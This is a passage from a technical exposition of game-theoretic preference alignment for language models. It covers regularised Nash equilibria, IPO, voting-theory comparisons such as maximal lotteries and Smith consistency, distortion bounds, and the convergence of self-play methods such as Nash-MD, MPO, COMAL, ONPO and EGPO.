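Now multiply both sides by π₁(y) − π₂(y) and add up over all responses. The left side becomes β[KL(π₁ ‖ π₂) + KL(π₂ ‖ π₁)]. The constant drops out, because both sets of probabilities add up to 1, and the right side becomes

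P(π₁ ≻ π₁) + P(π₂ ≻ π₂) − [P(π₂ ≻ π₁) + P(π₁ ≻ π₂)] = 1/2 + 1/2 − 1 = 0.

The two divergences therefore add up to zero. A divergence is never negative and is zero only between identical policies, so π₁ and π₂ are the same. If β = 0, the left side is zero for any two policies, so we can't conclude that π₁ and π₂ are the same.

Regularisation makes the equilibrium unique but weakens its guarantee. Suppose the reference policy gives A, B and C a third of the time each, and β = 0.1. The regularised equilibrium then gives A 28% of the time, B 20% and C 52%. An opponent that always answers C beats it 54% of the time. But that opponent is far from the reference policy, so its penalty is 0.110, against 0.008 for the equilibrium. Its payoff in the penalised game is therefore 0.536 − 0.110 + 0.008, or about 0.43, which is less than the 0.5 for a tie.

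In general, the penalised game guarantees that the regularised equilibrium π* satisfies

P(π* ≻ π') ≥ 1/2 + β · KL(π* ‖ π_ref) − β · KL(π' ‖ π_ref).

π* therefore wins at least half the time against any opponent that is no further from the reference policy than it is. The guarantee is weaker against more distant opponents. Suppose the reference policy gives some response with probability e^(−50), which is not small for one particular long text. A policy that always gives that response has a divergence of 50. With β = 0.01, its penalty is 0.5, and the inequality may then guarantee little more than a win rate of at least 0% for π*. A smaller β strengthens the guarantee but allows the policy to move into regions where the preference model is less reliable.

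The duality gap also has a penalised version, which uses the penalised payoff instead of the plain win probability. Zhou and colleagues note that this version is zero only at the regularised equilibrium. The ordinary gap can still be positive when the penalised gap is zero. In the example with β = 0.1, it is 0.15 on the margin scale.

Even when preferences fit Bradley–Terry perfectly, the penalty can also make the equilibrium differ from the policy with the highest average score. Munos and colleagues give an example with three responses whose scores are 0, 2.20 and 0.69. Suppose that a policy must give the first response exactly twice as often as the second, a restriction that a strong penalty can roughly impose. The highest average score, 0.73, comes from giving the first response two-thirds of the time and the second one-third. Always giving the third scores only 0.69, yet it beats that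 mixture in 50 of 99 comparisons. This happens because the second response's large lead in score raises the mixture's average, while the win rate depends only on how often a response wins.

### Beating one fixed opponent

There is a simpler way to drop the Bradley–Terry formula without turning to equilibria. Identity preference optimisation (IPO) keeps the idea of a best policy but defines it relative to one opponent, usually the policy μ that generated the data. Calandriello, Guo and colleagues (2024), in *Human Alignment of Large Language Models through Online Preference Optimisation*, write its objective as

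P(π ≻ μ) − β · KL(π ‖ π_ref).

Because μ never changes, each response has a fixed win rate against it, and that win rate serves as a score. The solution follows at once:

π(y) = π_ref(y) · e^(P(y ≻ μ)/β) / Z.

Like DPO, IPO can learn this policy directly from a file of comparisons. For a winner y_w and a loser y_l, its loss is

( log[π(y_w)/π_ref(y_w)] − log[π(y_l)/π_ref(y_l)] − 1/(2β) )².

DPO's loss keeps falling as the winner's lead over the loser grows, but IPO's is lowest when the lead is 1/(2β), so a pair on which judges always agree can't push the policy to an extreme. When judges disagree, the lead that minimizes the average loss for a pair is ℓ(y, y')/(2β). In a cycle, no policy can match these leads for every pair. The policy with the lowest average loss across pairs gives each response a lead that depends on its average margin against μ, so minimizing a loss on single pairs also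 optimizes the objective above.

The answer depends heavily on μ. *How Sampling Shapes LLM Alignment* (2026) treats μ and the reference policy as separate inputs to the formula, so it can directly compare different ways of sampling the data.

In the running example, suppose μ and the reference policy both give the three responses equally often, and β = 0.01. IPO's policy then gives A about 97% of the time. It beats μ in 57% of comparisons, as intended, but loses to C in 69%. If μ instead gives C 80% of the time and A and B 10% each, B has the highest win rate against μ, at 54%. With a small enough β, IPO then favours B, even though A beats B 90% of the time.

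The ordinary equilibrium depends only on the preferences, so how often each response appears in the data (μ) does not change it. The regularised equilibrium also depends on the reference policy and β. With equal reference probabilities and β = 0.01, it gives A 15% of the time, B 27% and C 58%. This is close to the ordinary equilibrium, whereas IPO gives A 97% of the time. These comparisons assume that the preferences are known exactly. With limited data, μ matters again because a learner may know some preferences much better than others.

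The formula for IPO differs from the one for the regularised equilibrium only in using the win rate against μ instead of the win rate against π itself. Calandriello and colleagues prove that this difference disappears if IPO draws both responses in each comparison from the policy it is currently training. The opponent then changes along with the policy, and training can settle only at the regularised equilibrium.

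## Is an equilibrium policy a good thing to aim for?

An equilibrium policy is hard to beat, but it is not necessarily a good compromise between people who disagree. Training on many people's comparisons resembles an election with responses as the candidates, so researchers judge the training target by the standards of social choice theory, the study of voting rules. A reward model ranks responses by their average win rate, as does the Borda count, a voting rule in which each voter gives a candidate one point for every rival ranked below it. The equilibrium policy corresponds to the maximal lottery, Kreweras and Fishburn's voting rule that draws the winner at random.

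### The case from voting theory

*Jackpot! Alignment as a Maximal Lottery* (Maura-Rivero, Lanctot and colleagues, 2025) compares the Borda count with the maximal lottery, using an example of five people choosing a colour. Two of them rank red first, then green, then blue. The other three rank blue first, then red, then green. Red wins the Borda count by 7 points to 6, even though most people put blue first. Without green, blue would win by 3 to 2, so including a colour that everyone ranks below red changes the winner from blue to red. The maximal lottery picks blue with or without green.

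They also trained Gemma 2 2B, a small language model, on 2,048 comparisons drawn from this population. After reward-based training it nearly always answered red, and after self-play it nearly always answered blue. When the population's preferences formed a cycle, the model trained by self-play gave each colour about a third of the time, while reward-based training settled on one colour arbitrarily. These runs had no penalty for moving away from the reference policy, and self-play used the vote shares in the data instead of a learned preference model. The results illustrate the theory but don't show how often ordinary prompts produce such cases.

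A more abstract argument starts from Kenneth Arrow's theorem, published in 1950, that with three or more options, no deterministic rule for combining individual rankings into a collective one can meet three modest conditions: respecting unanimous preferences, comparing two options without regard to any third, and not simply copying one voter. Maura-Rivero and colleagues cite a 2020 proof by Brandl and Brandt that a rule can meet versions of these conditions if it may choose at random. The only such rule that also treats all voters alike is the one that produces maximal lotteries. The proof assumes that people rank lotteries in certain ways, so it has less force for anyone who doubts that people have such rankings over random answers.

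Maximal lotteries also ignore exact copies, as the reworded version of C showed. But Halpern, Micha and colleagues (2026), in *AI Alignment From Social Choice Perspectives*, point out that a near copy can change the lottery however close it is. In the running example, the equilibrium gives C with probability 4/7. If we add a response D that does exactly as well as C against A and B but beats C 50.1% of the time, D takes the whole 4/7 and C's probability falls to zero. Users would hardly notice, since C and D are almost the same. Reward models are sensitive to near copies too, but Halpern and colleagues describe a correction that gives less weight to responses with many close neighbours, so developers can get some protection against copies without giving up scores.

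### Which payoffs respect majorities

A response that beats every other possible response may be rare. When there isn't one, voting theorists look at the Smith set, the smallest group of responses whose members each beat every response outside the group. Maura-Rivero and colleagues suggest that for a request to summarise the French Revolution, the set might contain many good summaries, none of which beats all the others. If one response does beat all others, it is the set's only member. If no two responses tie, an equilibrium policy gives only responses from the Smith set, a property called Smith consistency.

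Shi, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *Fundamental Limits of Game-Theoretic LLM Alignment*, ask whether this depends on using the win probability as the payoff. They replace P(y ≻ y') with Ψ(P(y ≻ y')), where Ψ is any function, and assume that no two responses tie. They prove that the equilibrium always picks the majority winner, when there is one, if and only if

Ψ(t) ≥ Ψ(1/2) for t ≥ 1/2, and Ψ(t) < Ψ(1/2) for t < 1/2.

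For Smith consistency, when Ψ is continuous at 1/2, the necessary and sufficient condition is

Ψ(t) + Ψ(1 − t) = 2Ψ(1/2) for all t, and Ψ(t) < Ψ(1/2) for t < 1/2.

Errors in a learned preference model act like a change of payoff, so the first result applies to them too. A model can be wrong about the size of every majority and still lead to the right winner, as long as it gets the direction of each majority right and treats a response as even with itself. The second result also requires the two win probabilities for a pair to add up to 1. Shi and colleagues note that several preference models in use do not guarantee this, so training with them could favour responses outside the Smith set.

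Many payoffs meet both conditions, including the logarithm of the odds, and they can lead to different mixtures. In the running example, the equilibrium policy gives A 14% of the time, B 29% and C 57% when the payoff is the win probability, and 12%, 25% and 64% when it is the log-odds. Respecting majorities therefore doesn't determine how often a policy should give each response in a cycle.

### Minority views

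Liu and colleagues prove that, without ties, the equilibrium mixes several responses if and only if no response beats all the others. One direction is simple. If an equilibrium policy always gives the same response, no other response beats that one, so without ties it beats all the others. A mixture must also contain at least three responses. If it contained only two, an opponent could beat it by always giving the better of the two, which ties with itself and beats the other.

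They also estimate how often one response beats all others when m labellers independently rank n responses according to the Luce model with bounded weights. Apart from logarithmic factors, the probability shrinks in proportion to

n^(1 − m/⌈m/2⌉),

where ⌈m/2⌉ is m/2 rounded up. With three labellers this is 1/√n, so a hundred times as many responses makes a winner about ten times rarer. Liu and colleagues conclude that equilibrium training will usually preserve minority preferences. But these are small panels again, whose majorities can differ by chance from the population's. In an unlimited population, the response with the largest weight beats all the others, so some of the predicted variety comes from sampling error.

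A large minority can also lose out entirely. If 51% of people prefer one of two responses, the equilibrium policy always gives that response, so the other 49% never get the one they prefer. A preference-matching policy would give each response in proportion to its support, 51% and 49% of the time. No payoff that always picks majority winners can produce this split. Shi and colleagues prove more broadly that no smooth and learnable payoff based on pairwise preferences can guarantee a unique equilibrium that matches the target proportions, even when preferences fit the Bradley–Terry formula. But proportional answers are not always desirable. If 10% of people prefer a false answer to a factual question, a model should not give it 10% of the time.

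Another way to serve minorities is to offer each user a choice of responses. In *Asymptotic Universal Alignment*, Cai and Zheng (2026) have a model produce k responses, then compare the user's favourite with a single response from a rival, counting a tie as a success. In the 51–49 example with k = 2, the equilibrium policy gives the same response twice, so it still succeeds only 51% of the time against a rival that always gives the other response. A policy that gives each response half the time includes both in half of its pairs, and succeeds at least 87% of the time against any rival.

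Cai and Zheng prove that the best success rate anyone can guarantee in general with k responses is k/(k + 1), which is 2/3 for two responses and 9/10 for nine. They reach it using a game with k + 1 players, each of whom gives one response and wins if the user likes it best. At an equilibrium where all players use the same policy, each wins with probability 1/(k + 1), ties aside, and none can gain by switching. A rival facing k responses from that policy therefore wins at most 1/(k + 1) of the time. The game depends on how people choose among several responses, which pairwise win rates alone do not determine.

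Adding players does not help by itself. If each player's payoff is its average pairwise win rate against the others, it is still an equilibrium for every player to use the two-player equilibrium policy, so sampling several responses may produce no more variety than before.

### Random answers and Stackelberg learning

Under a mixed equilibrium, two users who ask the same question may get different answers. A random choice between conflicting pieces of advice is more troubling than the variation in wording that language models already show. Pásztor, Kleine Buening and Krause (2025), in *Stackelberg Learning from Human Feedback*, object that this randomness can be undesirable where consistency and reliability are critical. The penalty for moving away from the reference policy doesn't remove the randomness, because the regularised equilibrium assigns some probability to every response that the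 reference policy can produce.

Their alternative is a Stackelberg game, in which the players move in turn. A leader gives a response, and a follower sees it and tries to give a better one. Without penalties, the leader's goal is

max_y min_y' P(y ≻ y').

Randomising doesn't help the leader, because the follower's reply can depend on the response the leader actually gave. In the running example, the leader always gives C, because C's worst defeat is the narrowest. The follower replies to C with B, to B with A, and to A with C. Applying the follower repeatedly therefore goes round the cycle, so a user can look through the contenders in a few steps.

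The leader is consistent, but its fixed answer loses to B 60% of the time, whereas no opponent beats the equilibrium mixture more than half the time. The follower has an easier task than an equilibrium policy because it sees the response it has to beat, so its wins over the leader don't show that it is a better policy for answering first. With positive penalties on both players, the Stackelberg game has a unique solution, but the leader's policy may again be random.

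### Strength of feeling

Majority margins count a slight preference as much as a strong one. To measure the possible cost, Gölz, Haghtalab and Yang (2025), in *Distortion of AI Alignment*, give each user a utility u between 0 and 1 for every response. They assume that each user's choices follow a separate Bradley–Terry formula:

P(y ≻ y') = σ(κ[u(y) − u(y')]).

The parameter κ measures how reliably users pick the response they value more. With κ = 5, a user picks that response 99% of the time if the utilities differ by 1, but only 62% of the time if they differ by 0.1. Win rates therefore give some information about how strongly users prefer one response to another.

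The distortion of a training method is the highest average utility that any allowed policy could achieve, divided by the average utility of the policy that the method produces, in the worst case over all populations. A distortion of 1 is perfect, and a distortion of 2 means that users may get half the utility they could have had. The bounds below assume unlimited comparisons and use

D(κ) = (κ/2) · (1 + e^(−κ)) / (1 − e^(−κ)),

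which is close to κ/2 when κ is large.

| Limit on distance from the reference policy | Equilibrium training | Reward-based training |
|---|---|---|
| None | D(κ) | At least about κ for large κ, at most D(κ)² |
| A cap on the KL divergence | D(κ) | Can grow exponentially with κ |

For κ = 5, D(κ) is 2.5 and its square is 6.4. When divergence is capped, the trained policy is compared with the best policy under the same cap. The guarantee for equilibrium training also holds with a penalty instead of a cap, if the trained policy is compared with policies no further from the reference policy than it is.

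The proof for equilibrium training is short. The curve σ has its steepest slope at zero, and its average slope between 0 and κ is lower. Gölz and colleagues use these two slopes to bound the win rate of any policy π against any policy π':

P(π ≻ π') − 1/2 ≤ κ[L · U(π) − ℓ · U(π')],

where U is average utility, L = 1/4 is the steepest slope and ℓ = [σ(κ) − 1/2]/κ is the average slope. Now let π be the equilibrium policy and π' the policy with the highest average utility. The left side is at least zero, because no policy beats the equilibrium more than half the time. Hence U(π')/U(π) ≤ L/ℓ, which equals D(κ).

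Some loss of average utility is unavoidable when each user provides only one comparison. Suppose κ = 5 and about 20% of users value one response at 1 and all the others at 0. The remaining 80% value that response at 0 and the others at 0.1. Every response then beats every other exactly half the time, although the first has an average utility of 0.20 and the others only 0.08. The comparisons therefore can't be used to identify the best response. Gölz and colleagues use such populations to prove that, when there are many possible responses, no method can guarantee a distortion below D(κ) from one comparison per user. The guarantee for equilibrium training is therefore the best possible with such data.

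The mix of responses in the data can make reward-based training do much worse. Suppose again that κ = 5, and that 97% of users value A at 0.2, B at 0 and C at 1, while 3% value B at 1 and the others at 0. People prefer A to B 71% of the time. But B beats C 3.6% of the time and A beats C only 3.2% of the time, because a few users strongly prefer B. If C makes up 99% of the responses in the data, the reward model scores B above A. If the reference policy also rarely gives C, and the cap on divergence keeps C rare, reward-based training shifts towards B, whose average utility is 0.03, rather than A, whose average utility is 0.19.

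This example needs data that differ greatly from the reference policy's own responses. When the reference policy generates the data, Gölz and colleagues have shown only that the distortion of reward-based training can reach about κ. The two methods may then differ by a factor of about two in the worst case, and we can't tell from the bounds how either performs on a typical population.

### Modelling types of people

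An equilibrium can also favour an answer that nobody feels strongly about. Shirali, Nasr-Esfahany and colleagues (2025), in *Direct Alignment with Heterogeneous Preferences*, imagine three equally common types of user who want a summary:

| Type | Short | Medium | Long |
|---|---|---|---|
| First | 0 | 1 | 4 |
| Second | 4 | 1 | 0 |
| Third | 0 | 1 | 0 |

The short and long summaries each have an average reward of 1.33, compared with 1 for the medium one. Shirali and colleagues use the example to criticise DPO, which ranks the medium summary first. The equilibrium policy does no better if each type's choices follow the Bradley–Terry formula. The medium summary then beats each of the others 50.3% of the time, so the policy always produces it.

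Shirali and colleagues propose maximising the average reward over types instead. Comparisons reveal only differences in reward, so the ranking of responses should not change if all of one type's rewards rise by the same amount. They prove that, under weak conditions, only weighted sums of the types' rewards give a well-defined target, which rules out maximising the reward of the worst-off type. Weighting each person equally then gives the average.

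However, they also prove that no method can learn this average from anonymous comparisons, even with unlimited data, because populations with different average rewards can produce identical win rates, as in the example with 20% and 80% of users. Knowing that two comparisons came from the same person is enough for an approximate correction to DPO. If every type judges every pair, a loss that trains the policy directly can find the right one with enough data. But it uses only the pairs on which all types agree, and Shirali and colleagues prove that no such loss can use the others. To use all the data, a developer would have to train a separate reward model for each type, which takes more computing and storage.

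Halpern and colleagues describe other ways to collect the missing information. Under some conditions, two comparisons per person are enough to recover how preferences vary across the population. The time a person takes to choose can also indicate how strongly they feel.

### Separate criteria and bad outcomes

Another approach keeps the game but has judges compare responses on several criteria separately, instead of merging them into one win rate. The developer sets a target win rate for each criterion. A Blackwell winner is the policy whose win rates stay closest to those targets against the opponent that pushes them furthest away.

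The reader in the earlier example ranks three answers A, B, C for accuracy, B, C, A for clarity and C, A, B for brevity, and prefers whichever of two answers wins on more criteria. The equilibrium policy gives each answer a third of the time. Against an opponent that always answers A, it wins half the time overall but only one-sixth of the time on accuracy. No policy can guarantee more than one-sixth on all three criteria, so a target of one-half on each cannot be met. If the developer requires one-half only on accuracy, always answering A meets the target. The method makes this trade-off explicit, but someone still has to choose the targets. When several policies come equally close to the targets, a maximum-entropy version of the method selects the most varied one.

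Horwitz, Gonzales and colleagues (2026), in *Structure from Strategic Interaction & Uncertainty*, object that an average win rate also hides rare but serious failures. Two policies can both win half the time even if one occasionally gives an answer that almost everyone rejects. Their risk-sensitive games replace the average with a measure that gives more weight to bad outcomes, such as the average over the worst tenth of comparisons. They prove that such a game, with a penalty for leaving the reference policy, still has a unique equilibrium in which both players use the same policy. A developer can therefore still train a single model against itself. The main version measures risk over the opponent's responses. To protect particular groups, the developer also needs to know how preferences differ between groups.

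## How does self-play reach an equilibrium?

Self-play trains a policy against itself or its earlier versions. Suppose a developer knows exactly how often each response beats every other and only has to compute the equilibrium. With three responses, solving a few equations is enough. But a language model can write far too many responses to list, so the developer needs a method that improves the policy step by step, using responses the policy itself writes.

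### The basic update

The simplest idea is to replace the policy at each step with the best reply to it. In the running example, where A beats B 90% of the time, B beats C 60% and C beats A 70%, the policy would cycle through the three responses forever. Even the average policy over a full cycle, which chooses each response a third of the time, loses to A in 57% of comparisons.

Smaller steps work better. Let π_t be the policy at step t, and let the next policy maximise

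P(π ≻ π_t) − (1/s) · KL(π ‖ π_t),

where s is the step size. This is the penalised objective for a score, with the win rate against the current policy as the score and the current policy as the reference. The solution therefore has the familiar form:

π_{t+1}(y) = π_t(y) · e^(s · P(y ≻ π_t)) / Z_t.

The update multiplies each response's probability by the exponential of s times its win rate, then rescales the results to sum to 1. Researchers call this rule multiplicative weights, or Hedge. It belongs to the mirror descent family, whose methods differ in how they measure the distance between policies.

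Suppose the policy starts by giving A, B and C a third of the time each, and that s = 2. Against this policy, A wins 56.7% of the time, B 40% and C 53.3%. The update multiplies the policy's probabilities of giving A, B and C by 3.11, 2.23 and 2.91. After rescaling, the policy gives A 38% of the time, B 27% and C 35%.

### From low regret to equilibrium

Regret measures how much better a player would have done by using one fixed policy throughout. Over T steps of self-play it is

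Reg(T) = max_π Σ_t [P(π ≻ π_t) − P(π_t ≻ π_t)].

A policy wins half the time against itself, so the second term is always 1/2. Let π̄ be the average iterate, the equal mixture of the T policies. An opponent's win rate against π̄ is the average of its win rates against those policies, so the strongest opponent beats π̄ with probability 1/2 + Reg(T)/T. On the probability scale, the duality gap of π̄ is therefore 2Reg(T)/T. If regret grows more slowly than the number of steps, the average iterate approaches equilibrium. *A Horizon-Independent Regret Bound for Optimistic Hedge in General-Sum Games* (Ha, 2026) traces the connection between regret and equilibrium to work by Blackwell and Hannan in the 1950s.

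Multiplicative weights has low regret, and the proof is short. For any fixed policy π, the update formula gives

KL(π ‖ π_t) − KL(π ‖ π_{t+1}) = s · P(π ≻ π_t) − log Z_t.

Here Z_t is the average of e^(s · P(y ≻ π_t)) over the current policy's responses. The win rates in the exponent lie between 0 and 1 and average 1/2, so a standard inequality, Hoeffding's lemma, gives log Z_t ≤ s/2 + s²/8. Substitute this, add up over all steps, and divide by sT. All the divergences cancel except the first and last, which leaves

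P(π ≻ π̄) − 1/2 ≤ KL(π ‖ π_1)/(sT) + s/8.

Let D be the largest possible divergence from the starting policy. With s = √(8D/T), the duality gap is at most √(2D/T). *Improving LLM General Preference Alignment via Optimistic Online Mirror Descent* (Zhang, Yu and colleagues, 2025) states the same rate with a larger constant.

This rate is slow. With three responses and an even start, D is log 3, and it takes about 5,500 steps to guarantee that no opponent beats the average policy more than 51% of the time. Guaranteeing 50.5% takes four times as many steps. If the starting policy produces some long text with probability e^(−50), the 51% guarantee against an opponent that always writes that text takes 250,000 steps. Zhang and colleagues mention three iterations as typical for language models. After three steps, if D is above 1.5, the bound does not rule out an opponent that always wins.

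Self-play converges faster when one response clearly beats the rest. Swamy and colleagues prove that if one response beats every other by more than Δ, and the others beat one another by at most Δ, the gap to equilibrium after T rounds shrinks roughly in proportion to 1/(ΔT).

### One policy for both players

The usual way to solve a zero-sum game is to train two players against each other. For language models, this requires holding two large networks in memory, and such training is often unstable. Swamy and colleagues prove that one player is enough for the preference game, and they call their method Self-Play Preference Optimization (SPO).

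Suppose both players start with the same policy and use the same update rule. Because the game is symmetric and both face the same opponent, each response has the same win rate for either player. Both players therefore make the same update, and by induction their policies remain identical. One policy playing against itself produces the same sequence as two players would, so the regret bound still applies. The argument works with any low-regret method, not only multiplicative weights.

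### The last policy circles while the average settles

The guarantee covers the average iterate, but the last iterate, the final policy of the run, can behave quite differently. The table continues the example with s = 2 and gives the probabilities of A, B and C as percentages.

| Step | Current policy | Strongest opponent wins | Average so far | Strongest opponent wins |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 33, 33, 33 | 56.7% | 33, 33, 33 | 56.7% |
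| 2 | 38, 27, 35 | 54.8% | 36, 30, 34 | 55.2% |
| 3 | 40, 21, 38 | 55.9% | 37, 27, 36 | 54.7% |
| 10 | 16, 7, 77 | 52.5% | 32, 15, 53 | 54.8% |
| 20 | 1, 21, 78 | 57.2% | 18, 14, 68 | 52.3% |
| 30 | 3, 61, 36 | 67.3% | 13, 23, 64 | 51.3% |
| 40 | 60, 15, 25 | 60.6% | 16, 30, 54 | 51.2% |

The current policy moves towards A, then C, then B, and then A again. Meanwhile the average approaches the equilibrium of 14%, 29% and 57%.

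To see why the average settles, add up the updates for any two responses y and y':

log[π_{T+1}(y)/π_1(y)] − log[π_{T+1}(y')/π_1(y')] = sT · [P(y ≻ π̄) − P(y' ≻ π̄)].

If the policy returned exactly to its starting point, the left side would be zero, and every response would do equally well against the average. In this game, only the equilibrium has that property. The policy never returns exactly, but dividing by sT makes the discrepancy small.

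A similar calculation shows that the policy spirals outwards. All three responses tie with the equilibrium policy π*, so P(π* ≻ π_t) is always 1/2 and

KL(π* ‖ π_{t+1}) − KL(π* ‖ π_t) = log Z_t − s/2.

The average of an exponential is at least the exponential of the average, so log Z_t is at least s/2. The distance from equilibrium therefore never falls, and it rises whenever some response does better than another against the current policy. In the example, it grows from 0.14 to 0.46 in 40 steps. Smaller steps slow this drift but cannot reverse it. The policy drifts away because the equilibrium mixes all three responses. If one response beats all the others, the last policy does converge to it when the steps are small enough.

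Research on general zero-sum games had found the same drift. According to *Chaos, Extremism and Optimism* (2020), earlier work showed that multiplicative weights approaches the boundary, where some options have zero probability, even when the equilibrium uses every option. *Stochastic Multiplicative Weights Updates in Zero-Sum Games* (2021) proves that when updates are random and the equilibrium uses every option, a policy that leaves any fixed region away from the boundary takes, on average, infinitely long to return. In *COMAL*, Liu, Oikonomou and colleagues (2026) tried several preference-training methods on another cycle of three responses. Repeated rounds of DPO or IPO, and the self-play method SPPO, all circled and moved away from equilibrium.

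Swamy and colleagues trained a simulated four-legged robot using a judge that preferred positions in the slice just ahead of the robot's current direction, so every direction lost to another. Over the course of training, the robot's final position moved in full circles. The average of the policies was close to what they expected of the equilibrium, although no single policy was.

To deploy the average, a developer would have to store every policy from the run and pick one at random for each prompt. Forty copies of a model with 8 billion parameters take up 640 gigabytes at two bytes per parameter. Averaging the parameters instead doesn't solve the problem, because the resulting network doesn't generally produce the average of the policies' probabilities. Developers therefore deploy the last policy or another single policy from the run, and much of the later theory concerns methods whose last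 iterate converges.

### Pulling the policy towards a reference

Most of these methods start from the regularised game. Including its penalty in the update gives

π_{t+1}(y) ∝ π_t(y)^(1−sβ) · π_ref(y)^(sβ) · e^(s · P(y ≻ π_t)),

where ∝ means that the right side still has to be rescaled. Each step now pulls the policy some way back towards the reference, which counteracts the outward drift. In the example with β = 0.1, s = 2 and an even reference policy, the last iterate reaches 28%, 20% and 52% by step 20 and stays there to the nearest percentage point. This is the regularised equilibrium.

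Liu and colleagues prove that if s is at most β/(β² + 1/2), each step multiplies the divergence from the regularised equilibrium by at most 1 − sβ/2. Convergence by a constant factor per step is called linear. With β = 0.1 and the largest allowed step, about 0.2, the divergence at least halves about every 70 steps. The example's step of 2 works even though it is about ten times larger than the theorem allows. *Magnetic Preference Optimization* (Wang, Ma and colleagues, 2024) uses another form of the same update, called magnetic mirror descent, in which the reference policy is the magnet.

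Nash-MD, which Munos and colleagues introduced earlier, also changes the opponent. It first mixes the current policy with the reference:

π_mix(y) ∝ π_t(y)^(1−sβ) · π_ref(y)^(sβ).

Nash-MD multiplies π_mix(y) by e^(s · P(y ≻ π_mix)), so responses compete against the mixture instead of the current policy. Munos and colleagues prove that after each step, the divergence from the regularised equilibrium is less than 2s² plus (1 − sβ) times its previous value. With a fixed step size s, the 2s² term can stop progress once the divergence is about 2s/β. In simulations by Zhou and colleagues, Nash-MD with a fixed step size improved quickly and then levelled off.

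If the steps shrink as 2/(β(t + 2)), the divergence after T steps is at most 8/(β²(T + 1)). For β = 0.1, the bound reaches 0.01 after about 80,000 steps. The bound doesn't get worse as the number of responses grows, or when the reference policy rarely gives some of them. An earlier analysis of the update against the current policy gave a convergence rate that depends on the reference policy's smallest probability, which is tiny for a language model.

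Both methods converge to the regularised equilibrium, which some opponents can still beat. A smaller β moves this equilibrium closer to the ordinary one, but also weakens the regularisation that makes the last iterate converge.

### Moving the reference policy

Magnetic Preference Optimization (MPO), from Wang and colleagues, and COMAL, from Liu and colleagues, both avoid this trade-off by solving a regularised game, making its solution the new reference policy, and repeating. β can stay the same in every round, and each solution is closer to the ordinary equilibrium than the last.

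To see why, let π_new be the equilibrium of the game whose reference is π_old. The formula for a regularised equilibrium says that

log π_new(y) − log π_old(y) = P(y ≻ π_new)/β + constant.

Multiply both sides by π*(y) − π_new(y) and add up over all responses. The right side becomes [P(π* ≻ π_new) − 1/2]/β, which is never negative because no policy beats π* more than half the time. Writing the left side in terms of divergences then gives

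KL(π* ‖ π_new) ≤ KL(π* ‖ π_old) − KL(π_new ‖ π_old).

The policy gets closer to equilibrium every time it moves. In the running example with β = 0.1, the successive solutions are:

| Games solved | A, B, C (%) | Divergence from equilibrium |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 33, 33, 33 | 0.143 |
| 1 | 28, 20, 52 | 0.061 |
| 2 | 18, 19, 63 | 0.027 |
| 3 | 12, 23, 65 | 0.014 |
| 4 | 11, 28, 62 | 0.007 |
| 5 | 12, 31, 57 | 0.003 |

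The policy still turns around the equilibrium, but now spirals inwards. The strongest opponent beats the fifth solution 51% of the time.

In general, both papers prove only that the process eventually reaches the ordinary equilibrium, with no bound on the number of games. Each game also needs many updates. Both theorems have versions that allow each game to be solved only approximately, since a developer can't tell exactly when training has reached an equilibrium. A developer who wants a bound on the number of steps can solve a single game with a very small β. Liu and colleagues show that this reduces the duality gap to ε in about 1/ε² steps, ignoring logarithmic factors.

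### Anticipating the opponent

The plain update overshoots because it responds to an opponent that is about to change. Optimistic methods try to predict the change. If policies move slowly, the last change in a response's win rate is a fair guess at the next one, so the update becomes

π_{t+1}(y) ∝ π_t(y) · e^(s · [2P(y ≻ π_t) − P(y ≻ π_{t−1})]).

In the running example with s = 2, each plain update near the equilibrium increases the distance to it by about 2.3%, while each optimistic update reduces that distance by about 2.4%.

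Zhang and colleagues apply this idea to language models as Optimistic Nash Policy Optimization (ONPO). In their proof, errors in the predicted win rates increase regret, but these errors can't be larger than the policy's movement, and the regret bound includes a negative term for that movement. With a step of at most 1/2, this term cancels the effect of the errors, so total regret stays below a constant and the average iterate's gap shrinks in proportion to 1/T. They state the gap as 4√D/T, but when D is above 1, the step limit means their proof gives a bound of about (4D + 1)/T. For three responses, this second bound still reduces the number of steps for a 51% guarantee from 5,500 to about 270. Ha proves that regret also stays bounded in games with any number of players, but how the bound depends on the size of the game is unknown.

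The last iterate of ONPO also converges. If the equilibrium is unique and s is at most 1/8, the iterate's divergence from equilibrium shrinks linearly, though by a factor that depends on the game and may be very close to 1. *Unregularized Linear Convergence in Zero-Sum Game from Preference Feedback* (Chen, Zhou and colleagues, 2025) replaces uniqueness with the condition that some equilibrium gives every response a positive probability. Linear convergence then begins after an initial phase.

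Extragradient Preference Optimization (EGPO), from Zhou and colleagues, measures the change in win rates instead of predicting it. Each iteration takes a trial step using win rates against the current policy, then measures new win rates against the trial policy and uses them to take the real step from the current policy. Both steps include the pull towards the reference, and the divergence from the regularised equilibrium shrinks by a factor of 1 − sβ per iteration. With a uniform reference and a small enough β, the last iterate also reaches a gap of ε in the ordinary game in about 1/(sε) iterations, ignoring logarithmic factors.

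However, the theorem requires s to be at most 1/(β + 2n + 1), where n is the number of responses. With β = 0.1 and 100 responses, the divergence is guaranteed to halve in about 1,400 steps, compared with 70 under Liu and colleagues' bound for the simpler regularised update. EGPO has the better guarantee only when n is below roughly 1/(2β). In small simulations, EGPO's advantage was greatest at β = 0.01, and the simpler update did about as well with larger β.

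### Comparing the guarantees

All the rates below assume exact win rates, and leave out constants and logarithmic factors.

| Method | Target | Iterate | Rate | Main conditions |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SPO with multiplicative weights | Ordinary equilibrium | Average | Gap of 1/√T | Step size suited to T |
| Nash-MD | Regularised equilibrium | Last | Divergence of 1/T | Shrinking steps |
| Magnetic mirror descent | Regularised equilibrium | Last | Linear | Small steps |
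| MPO | Ordinary equilibrium | Last | None given | Start gives every response some probability |
| COMAL | Ordinary equilibrium | Last | None given with a moving reference | Some equilibrium uses every response that the starting policy can give |
| ONPO | Ordinary equilibrium | Average | Gap of 1/T | Step of at most 1/2 |
| ONPO | Ordinary equilibrium | Last | Linear, factor unspecified | Unique equilibrium |
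| EGPO | Regularised equilibrium | Last | Linear | Step shrinks as responses are added |
| EGPO | Ordinary equilibrium | Last | Gap of n/T | Uniform reference, small β |

Two of these conditions are hard to meet with language models. If an equilibrium gives every response some probability, then each response must win exactly half its comparisons with the equilibrium policy. No response can win more than half, so if any won less, the policy would win less than half the time against itself, which is impossible. But a language model gives some probability to gibberish, which would lose nearly every comparison.

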